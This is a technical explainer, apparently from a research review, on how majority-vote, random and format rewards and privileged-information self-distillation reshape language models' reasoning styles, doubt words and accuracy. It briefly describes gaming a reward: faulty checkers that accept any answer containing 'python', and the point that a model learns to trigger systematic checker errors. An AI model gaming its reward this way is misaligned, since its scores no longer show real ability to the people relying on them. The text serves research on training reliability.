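| Format | Any with a final answer in a box, as the instructions ask | +13.8 |

They took the vote only once, from 64 answers to each training problem, so the winning answer could not change during training. Under every reward except the random one, the share of answers containing Python rose to around 90% within 15 steps. Under the random reward, it rose more slowly but reached 95.6%.

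### Which problems changed style

Shao and colleagues also compared how the model answered the 500 test problems before training and after 150 steps. Before training, it used code on 325 problems and plain language on 175.

| Reward | Stayed in code | Code to plain | Plain to code | Stayed in plain | Code at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 314 | 11 | 152 | 23 | 93.2% |
| Wrong labels | 301 | 24 | 129 | 46 | 86.0% |
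| Majority vote | 243 | 82 | 119 | 56 | 72.4% |
| Correct labels | 165 | 160 | 72 | 103 | 47.4% |

The format reward appears to be a clear case of the style most common overall overriding the style most common within individual problems. Of the 175 problems first answered in plain language, 152 were answered in code after training, while only 11 of the other 325 switched from code to plain language. If each starting answer was in the model's usual style for that problem, training replaced that style on those 152 problems with the one more common overall. The majority-vote reward produced a weaker form of this pattern.

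But one answer is a poor estimate of how often the model uses code on a given problem. If the model uses code on a problem 70% of the time, its first answer still has a 30% chance of being in plain language. If that happens and training then makes the model always use code on that problem, the problem is counted as a switch from plain language to code, even though the model already used code most of the time.

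The format figures fit this reading. Suppose the original model had a 67% chance of using code on 466 of the problems and a 32% chance on the other 34. Sampling one answer per problem would give about 325 answers in code and 175 in plain language. If the model then switched to its majority style for each problem, about 152 answers would change from plain language to code and 11 from code to plain language. But the counts would be the same if the original model had always used code on 325 problems and never on the other 175, and then all 152 switches to code would have gone against its majority style for those problems.

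A more mundane possibility is that the format reward favored code directly on almost every problem. Only 78.9% of the original model's answers followed the required format. Shao and colleagues note that the model tends to repeat itself and that answers with code often avoid this. An answer that repeats itself until it runs out of space never gets to the boxed final answer, so plain-language answers may have missed the reward more often.

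The majority-vote figures are harder to explain as competition between styles. Of the 138 problems that ended in plain language, 82 had begun in code. If every problem had moved to its own majority style, fewer than half of those 138 should have begun in code, and 82 or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Unfinished training could account for some of the excess, since a problem moving toward all code can still get a plain-language answer at step 150. But the vote was over answers, so there was no reason to expect it to favor the majority style.

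All these changes occurred on problems outside the training set. Even if the responses to every test problem shifted toward the majority behavior for that problem, the shift came from training on other prompts, which changed the parameters that all prompts share.

### When the vote works against the majority style

Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of the same size, used code in 92.2% of its answers. OLMo2-7B-SFT, an instruction-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, used it in 98.0%. Majority-vote training made code less common in both, so it cannot simply have amplified whichever style was most common overall.

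The rule for agreement with users also applies here: code spreads on a problem if it reaches the winning answer more often than plain language does, whatever its starting rate p(x). Under strong training, code ends at its share of the winning answers,

p(x)w₁ / (p(x)w₁ + (1 − p(x))w₀)

where w₁ is the share of code answers that reach the winning answer and w₀ is the same share for plain-language answers.

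Shao and colleagues did not report w₁ and w₀, but accuracy is a rough substitute where the vote usually picks the correct answer. The last column below uses the accuracies to calculate what the final rate of code use would be if all problems were alike and the correct answer always won the vote.

| Model | Answers with code | Correct with code | Correct in plain language | Code among correct answers |
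|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 35.0% or 28.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 88% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 96% |

The paper lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy when reasoning in plain language as 35.0% in its table and 28.0% in its introduction. The calculation uses 28.0% because only that figure is consistent with an overall accuracy of 49.4%. With either figure, the model is more accurate when it reasons in code.

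The rule predicts the right direction for both 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and for OLMo, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The plain-language accuracies of Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT are based on about 39 and 10 answers, respectively. Each model also chose which style to use for each problem, so it may have used plain language mostly for easier ones.

Qwen2.5-7B's use of code fell by more than it could have if each problem had moved to its own majority style. Averaged over the rewards that reduced code use, accuracy rose by 30.6 points, and 93.9% of that gain came from problems that switched from code to plain language, which is more than 140 of the 500 problems. Only 39 problems could have switched the other way, so code use must have fallen by at least about 20 points. If each problem had moved to its own majority style, code use could have fallen by at most 7.8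 points, because plain language had an average share of 7.8% and so could be the majority style on at most 15.6% of problems.

Voting on answers can produce a fall that large, even when each problem is treated separately, if the code answers are scattered and a few plain-language answers agree. Plain language may also have spread from problems where it won the vote to others where it would not have won. The published averages don't separate these two effects.

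A style's advantage can also reverse during training. With correct labels, code use in Qwen2.5-Math-7B first rose sharply and then fell below its starting rate, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the model's improving accuracy in plain language. By step 150, about 82% of its plain-language answers and 74% of its code answers were correct, whether it was trained on correct labels or on the majority vote. The model again used the two styles on different problems, which could explain the gap. If it doesn't, w₁ − w₀ had changed sign, and further training should have reduced code use.

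To check that style affects accuracy, Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell from 41.6% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. The increase supports their explanation. The fall is too large for style alone to explain, because plain-language answers had contributed only about 5 points of Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy. The forced opening must also have made its code worse.

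A reward can also favor Python directly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, describes an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues built a faulty checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training with this checker left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The damage from such a trigger depended on how often the model already produced it, multiplied by how much extra reward it earned. A trigger that worked only half the time earned too little extra reward to spread.

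### Why uninformative rewards help at all

The gains from the random reward are the hardest to explain. This reward favors no answer on average, so it should have no systematic effect on accuracy or style. The three main explanations researchers have proposed involve a detail of the training algorithm, leaked test problems and the strength of the starting model.

The algorithmic explanation concerns *clipping*, which keeps the model from moving too far during the several updates that GRPO typically makes from one batch of answers. In Shao and colleagues' setup, a rewarded token is no longer pushed up once its probability is more than 20% above its value at the start of the batch, and a penalized token is no longer pushed down once it is more than 20% below. A token that starts at 85% can never reach its upper limit of 102%, while one that starts at 2% reaches its limit at 2.4%. Likely tokens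 therefore have more room to rise, which would favor the local majority at each point in an answer.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer increased code use or reliably improved accuracy, though a few runs improved by chance. They first offered clipping as a conjecture, but the ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* makes it the main explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because the ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards, so a much smaller correction can have more effect over many updates if its direction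 is consistent.

Chen and colleagues find that clipping makes the model more certain. Their theory predicts that without clipping, random rewards will raise uncertainty in some contexts and lower it in others. With two options, uncertainty should fall on average if the more likely option has less than 82.4% of the probability, and rise if it has more. Clipping might therefore spread a common style without causing the gains in accuracy. Their evidence concerns accuracy and uncertainty, so it does not establish whether clipping causes the spread of code.

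Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, favor leaked test problems as the explanation for the gains. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word on 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model completed any problems from a newer benchmark. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady gains and random rewards did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorized material. Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation too, since most of the gains from uninformative rewards on the 2024 AIME disappeared on the 2025 exam, which came out after the models.

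But memorization can't be the whole explanation. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two models on logic puzzles that neither could complete from partial text. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on these puzzles from 27.2% to 53.6%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 60.4% to 69.2%. On BBH, a reasoning test that suited Qwen less well, its accuracy fell from 45.2% to 32.7%. They conclude that weak rewards work where a model can already solve many of the problems given several attempts. Their data contain exceptions. For example, a majority-vote reward slightly lowered accuracy on another kind of puzzle that they had classed as a good match for Qwen.

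Chen and colleagues also emphasize strength, and report gains in a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. They measure the harm done by random rewards as the useful signal lost compared with correct rewards. If n of G sampled answers are correct, the expected loss is

n(G − n) / G

With 16 samples, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, and it always equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided. The formula helps explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why random rewards would improve them.

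Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the strength of the model from the quality of the answers. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its initial training and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more carefully selected data. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With answers from the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Within each comparison, the same number of correct answers earned a reward, so that number can't explain the difference.

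A second experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a math problem remained, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the entire prompt was random, no run exceeded 23%. Training on prompts that contain no problem can't reinforce the majority answer to any problem, so the gains must have come from something more general that the instruction alone could bring out, such as a way of working through a solution.

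Leaked problems probably inflate the gains of Qwen models on MATH-500, and the starting model clearly matters in other ways too. But clipping is the only one of the three explanations that predicts which behavior should spread when the reward doesn't favor any behavior.

### Convergence on one format

Alibaba has not released Qwen's training data, so it is hard to know why the model writes Python. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Echo Chamber* by training small models from scratch on known mixtures of worked solutions. The TinyGSM collection contained Python solutions, OpenMathInstruct1 had code in a different format, and OpenMathInstruct2 used ordinary language. Each collection had distinctive features that made its format easy to recognize in the models' answers.

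The models were then trained on grade-school problems with a reward for correct answers. One format became dominant on test problems that were not part of the training, usually within a single pass through the training problems.

One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively. A second model, trained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1, began with a similar mix, but the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant. TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy suffered. Neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy was enough to predict both results.

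The format that came to dominate also depended on the model's size. On a mixture of all three collections, the 150-million-parameter model converged on TinyGSM, while a billion-parameter model converged on ordinary language, which had been its least common format. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to reach correct answers without code. This only partly fits the rule for styles, because TinyGSM was initially the more accurate format for the larger model. Ordinary language must have improved faster during training, or had an advantage on individual problems that doesn't show in the averages.

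These results count against the prediction that training amplifies whatever is most common overall. They also fit poorly with a strictly prompt-by-prompt account, under which a mixture of formats would remain if different problems favored different ones. Grade-school problems may be similar enough that one format is best on nearly all of them. If not, training on problems where a format succeeded must have made it more common on the others too. With a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model, some answers stayed in ordinary language and accuracy was similar, so the gains did not require complete convergence.

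### Measuring the style of each problem

Separating the majority within each problem from the majority overall requires measuring how often the model uses code on each problem. Yu, He and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues both drew 64 answers per problem on MATH-500 for other purposes, and Shao and colleagues drew 64 per training problem to choose their labels. Counting the answers that used Python in those samples would have given the starting rates.

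If a model uses code in 30% of its answers to a problem, an estimate from 64 samples has a standard error of about 6 points, so it would almost never show a majority. A single answer would wrongly suggest a majority 30% of the time. The starting rate should come from different samples than those used to pick out problems where code is rare, because some problems will look low by chance and their rates would appear to rise on a second measurement even without training.

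The table gives the forecasts for three invented problems in a model that prefers code overall.

| Code at the start | Code answers that win | Plain answers that win | If the problem's own style wins | If the overall style wins | If only the vote on answers matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 63% |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 33% |

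The top row is the cleanest test because code and plain language reach the winning answer equally often, so the vote on that problem favors neither style. If the share of code still rises toward 100%, the change must have come from other problems.

An experimenter could also reward style directly, by sampling answers to each problem and rewarding those in the more common style for that problem. On problems the model usually answers in plain language, this would reward plain language despite the overall preference for code. The experimenter could repeat the training with the same plain-language problems but more or fewer problems that the model usually answers in code. If the model ends up answering the plain-language problems in plain language whatever the mixture, the majority within each prompt has determined the outcome. If it switches to code on them once the code problems are numerous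 enough, the overall majority has overridden the majority within each prompt.

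## Expressions of doubt: when the teacher copy sees the answer

In on-policy self-distillation with privileged information, a student copy of the model gets only the problem, while a teacher copy also gets a solution or feedback. Because the training target comes from a different prompt than the student's, researchers could not predict how training would change a style even if they knew how often the model used it on every problem. Expressions of doubt are especially vulnerable. Models that reason at length often write "wait" or "let me check" before revising a step, but a copy that already has the solution has little reason to.

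### How the teacher's rate becomes the student's

In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, Robert and Qader (2026) define the loss as the average gap between the teacher's and the student's next-token probabilities at each position in the student's attempt. Training reduces this gap by changing only the student.

In the original version by Zhao and colleagues, the gap is the forward KL divergence from teacher to student. Apart from a cap on very large terms, its gradient with respect to the student's logit for token v (the score that the model converts into a probability) is

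p_student(v) − p_teacher(v)

A token therefore becomes less likely whenever the student gives it more probability than the teacher does, even if it is the student's favorite.

Suppose that, partway through a problem, the student continues with "wait, let me check" 40% of the time and with each of three other continuations 20% of the time. The teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, gives "wait, let me check" a probability of only 5%. Sampling from the student at a temperature of 0.5 and fine-tuning it on the samples would raise the student's rate of checking to 57%, because checking is its most common continuation. Training the student to match the teacher would lower the rate to 5%, although the student still doesn't have the solution.

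With a fixed teacher, the rate of checking stops falling at 5%. If the teacher is instead a copy of the updated student, the rate can fall further. Adding the solution to the prompt divided the odds of checking by about 13, and a second reduction of the same size would lower the rate to 0.4%. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found signs of such a feedback loop in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* Even a slowly updated teacher shortened answers and lowered accuracy more than a fixed one.

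### Shorter and more confident answers

Kim and colleagues first measured how a solution in the prompt changes what a model writes. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1, on 100 mathematics problems that the small model solved between an eighth and half of the time. They counted uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

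| Added to the prompt | Score | Tokens per answer | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning section | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer that the model wrote with the full solution available | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Most of the drop in doubt words comes from shorter answers, but the number per token also fell to about a third. Asking the model to express as much uncertainty as possible while it had the full solution raised the count only from 8.8 to 31.4, and training with that prompt still lowered accuracy.

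The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, when it had written those answers without help, but fell to 20.2% when it had written them with the solution available. The answers written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so the loss of other useful steps, and not just the loss of doubt, could have contributed to the drop. A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), targeted doubt more directly by fine-tuning five models on their own answers with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All five did worse on AIME 2024, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 43.3%.

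The main experiments used on-policy self-distillation with a fixed teacher and about 14,000 mathematics problems. When the teacher saw full solutions, the DeepSeek model lost about 40% of its accuracy on AIME 2024. Qwen3-1.7B lost about 46% and Qwen3-8B about 12%, both in their long-reasoning "thinking" mode. GRPO, which rewarded correct answers without a teacher, slightly improved the DeepSeek model. Removing the reasoning section from the teacher's solution reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

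One AIME problem involves counting the ways to fill a grid with digits so that two sum conditions hold. After self-distillation, the DeepSeek model derived that the top row must add up to 8, but didn't apply this constraint when counting and answered 1,000. The version trained with GRPO applied it and got the correct answer, 45.

### Why training scores can hide the loss

Self-distillation has worked well in other subjects. Hübotter and colleagues, who introduced the version Kim and colleagues used, reported higher accuracy than GRPO and shorter answers in science, tool use and programming. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how many kinds of problem the training covers. The chemistry questions came in only six main types, and the same 131 programming problems were used for both training and evaluation.

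To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores and made answers up to eight times shorter. But the model did worse on unseen problems from AIME 2024 and MATH-500 as the training set got smaller.

An average can hide the loss. Suppose the model's first approach works on 95% of training problems, and it solves the rest only if it stops to check. If the rate of checking falls from 40% to 5%, training accuracy falls only from 97% to about 95%. On a harder test where the first approach fails half the time, the same drop in checking lowers accuracy from 70% to 52.5%.

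A length limit can even make the loss look like a gain, because shorter answers are more likely to finish within it. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five thinking models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families. In the three models they tested at several length limits, self-distillation often helped at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but the advantage shrank or reversed at 32,000 or more. At the longest limit, all five models had lower average accuracy on three competitions than before training. The losses ranged from 0.8 to 6.4 points, and the largest was a relative drop of 17%.

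The damage can also appear in the training score. When Kim and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on the large problem set, that score fell sharply at first and remained below the score with GRPO.

### Whether lost doubt causes lost accuracy

Kaur and colleagues separated the effect of seeing the solution from the effect of distillation by training Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher. When the teacher received only the problem, the student's average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%, and its use of doubt words barely changed. When the teacher also received a solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%, and the share of doubt words among all tokens fell from 1.08% to 0.85%. In one attempt that reached the correct answer, the teacher with the solution gave the word "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did.

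Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence that losing these words can do harm. When they penalized the ten doubt words during GRPO, the model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though the decline was smaller than under self-distillation. The penalty applied even in correct answers, so it may also have discouraged useful reasoning near those words.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found evidence against doubt words as the main explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, the teacher lowered the probability of these words both when the student answered directly and when it reasoned at length, yet training improved accuracy with direct answers and reduced it with long reasoning. Removing the loss at doubt words changed how often the student used them by only about 1% and did not improve accuracy. However, they tested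 this only with direct answers, so it might still help with long reasoning, where self-distillation reduced accuracy.

The change may extend beyond words of doubt. Kaur and colleagues also counted forks, the positions with several plausible continuations that mattered in self-distillation for code. They defined a fork as a position where the teacher gave no token a probability of 25% or more. Showing the teacher a full solution reduced the median share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5% in Qwen3-4B's long reasoning, but left it near 6% in an instruction-tuned version. A model could therefore stop exploring alternatives even at positions where it never wrote "wait" or "maybe".

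### When the demonstration is the student's own answer

Nicolicioiu and colleagues, whose teacher receives a correct answer d as a demonstration, derive a formula for the result. They use the reverse KL divergence, which measures the gap from student to teacher, and add a penalty of weight β for leaving the starting distribution π₀. With strength s = 1/(1 + β), the optimal student is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(s · E_d[log(π₀(y | x, d) / π₀(y | x))])

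where E_d is the average over demonstrations. The log-ratio takes the place of a reward, and it is positive when a demonstration makes answer y more likely. The same formula holds for single tokens. In the example of checking, the log-ratio is log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1. Without a penalty, s is 1 and checking falls to 5%. With β = 1, s is one half and checking falls to 16%.

*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) uses the same log-ratio to explain the loss of doubt. When the teacher copy sees the solution, it assigns higher probability to tokens that the solution already implies and lower probability to tokens used for deliberation. The proposed remedy is to reverse the direction of the update.

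The formula doesn't inherently favor the student's majority, but the choice of demonstrations can. Suppose 75% of a model's correct answers to a problem use algebra and 25% use geometry, and each demonstration multiplies the odds of its own method by 4. If the demonstrations have the same proportions as the answers, the average change in the log-odds of algebra at s = 1 is

(0.75 − 0.25) · log 4 = log 2

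The odds of algebra double, which raises its share from 75% to 86%. Repeating the process with the new model as teacher and source of demonstrations raises it to 94%. A reward for correctness would have left the split at 75% to 25%. Self-distillation here amplifies the majority within the prompt, but only the majority among correct answers.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues found the expected loss of variety on science questions. The table gives averages over four subjects, with one demonstration per teacher.

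| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation gave better single attempts, but additional attempts solved fewer new problems. Token entropy did not reveal this loss, since it was higher after self-distillation than after GRPO.

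In a second task, the model had to find a path through a graph with several valid routes, some shorter than others. Self-distilled models explored the fewest kinds of route and failed on a harder test in which some routes were blocked. More varied demonstrations from other models did not help, perhaps because they did not make the teacher support all routes equally. The experiments also used a teacher that changed during training, whereas the formula assumes a fixed one.

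### When the method helps

Zhao and colleagues reported gains in mathematics with a fraction of the tokens that GRPO uses. In their setup, the student answered directly while the teacher had thinking mode on, so their contexts would have differed even if the teacher had not seen the solution. Zhang, Chow and colleagues tested how much the solution added. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points without a solution and 3.1 points with a polished one. The 1.3-point difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the student picking up habits of thinking mode.

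This could explain why the same method often harms students that already reason at length. When Kaur and colleagues turned off thinking during training but not evaluation, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy stayed at about 59%, but it fell to 53.2% when thinking was on during training. Instruction-tuned models benefited more reliably than thinking models, although they gained only about 0.6 points on a number puzzle.

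The kind of information the teacher receives also matters. In experiments by Kaur and colleagues, a final answer alone harmed long reasoning less than a full solution did. Robert and Qader describe a comparison by Kara and Ersoy in which giving the teacher a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones beat giving it a reference solution by 5.3 points. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) concludes that useful information must produce a strong training signal at the student's errors, and that helping the teacher solve the problem is not enough.

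A teacher that would always answer correctly by itself can still teach the student nothing. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a task in which any string of identical bits is correct and the student picks each bit at random. The teacher sees the last bit of the student's finished attempt and predicts that bit at every position, so it would always produce a correct string by itself. But the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's predictions average to an even split at each position. The student already predicts an even split, so training leaves it unchanged.

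In other cases the student learns behavior that makes sense only with the hidden information. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students that received only a question sometimes referred to "the given solution". Consistency training uses the same kind of transfer to reduce sycophancy, but the answers it carries over from neutral prompts are usually appropriate in the new context.

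Therefore, if self-distillation amplifies a majority behavior here, it amplifies the one most common in the teacher's context, which may not be the most common in the context where the student is used.

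## Majority-vote training when many prompts share one update

If majority-vote training only moved a model's answers to each problem toward the most common one, its accuracy could not exceed that of its initial majority vote, apart from chance. Zuo and colleagues recorded accuracy above this limit. On MATH-500, the majority answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right on 66.4% of problems before training and 85.2% afterwards, and even the average accuracy of single answers rose above 66.4%. Wilson and colleagues conclude that information about correctness must move between problems. They therefore argue that the right unit of analysis is the batch update, the single change to the shared parameters that training computes from many prompts at once.

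### How prompts push one another

Each prompt i contributes a gradient gᵢ, the direction in which its own rewards would move the parameters. Training adds up the gradients of all B prompts in the batch and takes one step along the total. Let h be the direction that would raise the expected correct reward on some prompt q. For a small step, the change in that reward is proportional to

h · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) = h · g_q + Σ (over i ≠ q) h · gᵢ

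One term comes from the prompt itself and the other B − 1 come from other prompts. Those B − 1 terms would all be zero if every prompt had its own parameters, as assumed in the calculation for separate contexts.

In real models, the effects of one prompt's gradient on other prompts' outputs are far from zero. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a prompt's own gradient changed its output only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as an equal step along another prompt's gradient. In a large batch, most of the change in a prompt's output therefore comes from the other prompts. The table gives the share that came from the prompt's own gradient.

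| Model | 8 prompts | 16 prompts | 64 prompts | 128 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.8% | 3.4% | 0.38% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.4% | 0.86% | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.7% | 25.7% | 0.83% | not measured |

At practical batch sizes the share is below 1%, though the percentages somewhat understate a prompt's own influence. The measure of change grows with the square of the step, so a share of 0.38% corresponds to a push that is still only about 6% as large as the whole batch's.

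Wilson and colleagues examined whether the other prompts could push the update in useless or harmful directions. They looked at the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had 256 prompts with 16 responses each. On 76 of these prompts, some responses were correct but the majority answer was wrong, so the vote rewarded the wrong answer. According to a calculation from the gradients, the full batch update still raised the expected correct reward on 82% of the 76. The other prompts contributed 0.075 to the cosine between the update and the direction that would have helped the wrongly rewarded prompt. (A cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors.) With correct labels on every prompt, they would have contributed 0.074.

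The prompt's own mislabeled gradient contributed a tiny but positive 0.007, which is odd for a push toward a wrong answer. Formatting may explain it. About a third of the model's initial responses had no readable final answer, and such responses get zero reward whether they are scored against the vote or the known answer. Training on a wrong majority answer therefore still teaches the model to finish with a readable one. Some of the help from other prompts may also come from improved formatting.

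### Why scattered errors cancel

Let eᵢ be the error on prompt i: the gradient from the vote minus the gradient from the correct label. It is zero wherever the vote is right. The squared length of the total error is

‖Σ eᵢ‖² = Σ ‖eᵢ‖² + Σ (over i ≠ j) eᵢ · eⱼ

If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel in the second sum. A hundred errors of length 1 then add up to a vector of length about 10, because the total grows only as the square root of their number. If every error instead contains the same vector c, the total contains 100c. The gradients from correct labels do have a common part, so in a large batch their sum grows almost in proportion to the number of prompts. Enlarging the batch therefore makes scattered errors small relative to the correct signal, however frequent they are, but shared errors grow as fast as that signal.

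How large the batch must be depends on ρ, the average alignment between pairs of vectors, which is 0 for unrelated vectors and 1 for identical ones. For B vectors of typical length v, Wilson and colleagues give the length of the sum as

v · √(B · (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

Even a slight alignment becomes important. With ρ = 0.02, the common part overtakes the scattered part at about 50 prompts.

In this invented example, the vote is wrong on a quarter of the prompts, and the correct-label gradients have an alignment of 0.02. Each error is perpendicular to the correct update and as long as a correct-label gradient. The table gives the length of the total error as a percentage of the length of the correct update.

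| Prompts in the batch | Errors unrelated | Errors with an alignment of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44% | 46% |
| 64 | 33% | 42% |
| 256 | 20% | 38% |
| 1,024 | 11% | 36% |
| No limit | 0% | 35% |

With 16 prompts it hardly matters whether the errors have anything in common. With 1,024 it matters a great deal.

The vote's measured errors on different prompts were close to unrelated. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the correct-label gradients had an alignment of 0.022 on prompts where the majority answer was correct and 0.0066 on prompts where it was wrong. The vote's errors had alignments of 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward. This is plausible because a wrong fraction on a geometry problem has little in common with a wrong count on a dice problem.

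Because of sampling noise, even two correct-label updates from different halves of a batch had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84 with each other. After correcting for this noise, Wilson and colleagues estimate that the expected vote update and the expected correct-label update had a cosine of 1, within error, in all five models they tested.

That comparison leaves out prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because correct labels give no gradient there, although the vote often does. Including these prompts raised the perpendicular part of the vote's update from 43% to 75% of the length of the correct update. The estimated cosine was 0.985, still within error of 1, so the extra errors seem to have been scattered too, but a single batch contained many more of them.

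### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

The argument predicts that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. If each reward r of 0 or 1 flips with probability ε, its expected value becomes

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

GRPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt, which removes the constant ε and leaves the original update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. At an error rate of 20%, the expected update has the same direction and 60% of the original length.

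For comparison, they flipped the same fraction of labels by a common rule, which marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong responses as correct. This favors short responses on every prompt. The table gives the estimated cosine with the correct-label update. (Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.)

| Labels flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
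| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

With three labels in ten flipped by length, training would start to move the model away from correct answers.

A shared error doesn't have to be this damaging. A learned reward model's errors had an alignment of 0.054, slightly higher than the length rule's, but its update still had a cosine of 0.98 with the correct one. This can happen when the shared part of the error is small compared with the correct signal or points in much the same direction. Alignment can therefore indicate a possible problem, but it doesn't measure how large the problem is.

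Full training runs show a contrast similar to the one in these gradient measurements. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. A checker that accepted any answer close enough to the correct one left accuracy stuck at a lower level. A narrower checker, which accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, made fewer errors at the start but led to a worse outcome. Its one-sided errors probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate every time, while errors on both sides partly offset each other.

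According to Gupta and Joshi, the difference is that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that errors in real data are often systematic, which limits how far the result for random flips applies to human labels.

### Wrong majorities that turned right

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of prompts, once with majority-vote labels and once with correct labels. They then tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which were almost entirely absent from the training data. Before training, the majority answer among 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps of training on majority votes, it was right on 13 of those 66. It became wrong on 3 of the 68 problems where it had been right.

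Some changes in the majority answer would occur by chance on problems where the model's answers are closely divided. When the researchers split the trained model's answers to each problem into two halves, the majority was wrong in the first half and right in the second on 4 of 55 problems, or 7%. Training changed the majority from wrong to right on 13 problems, or 20%. The difference suggests that chance doesn't explain all of the changes, but both counts are small.

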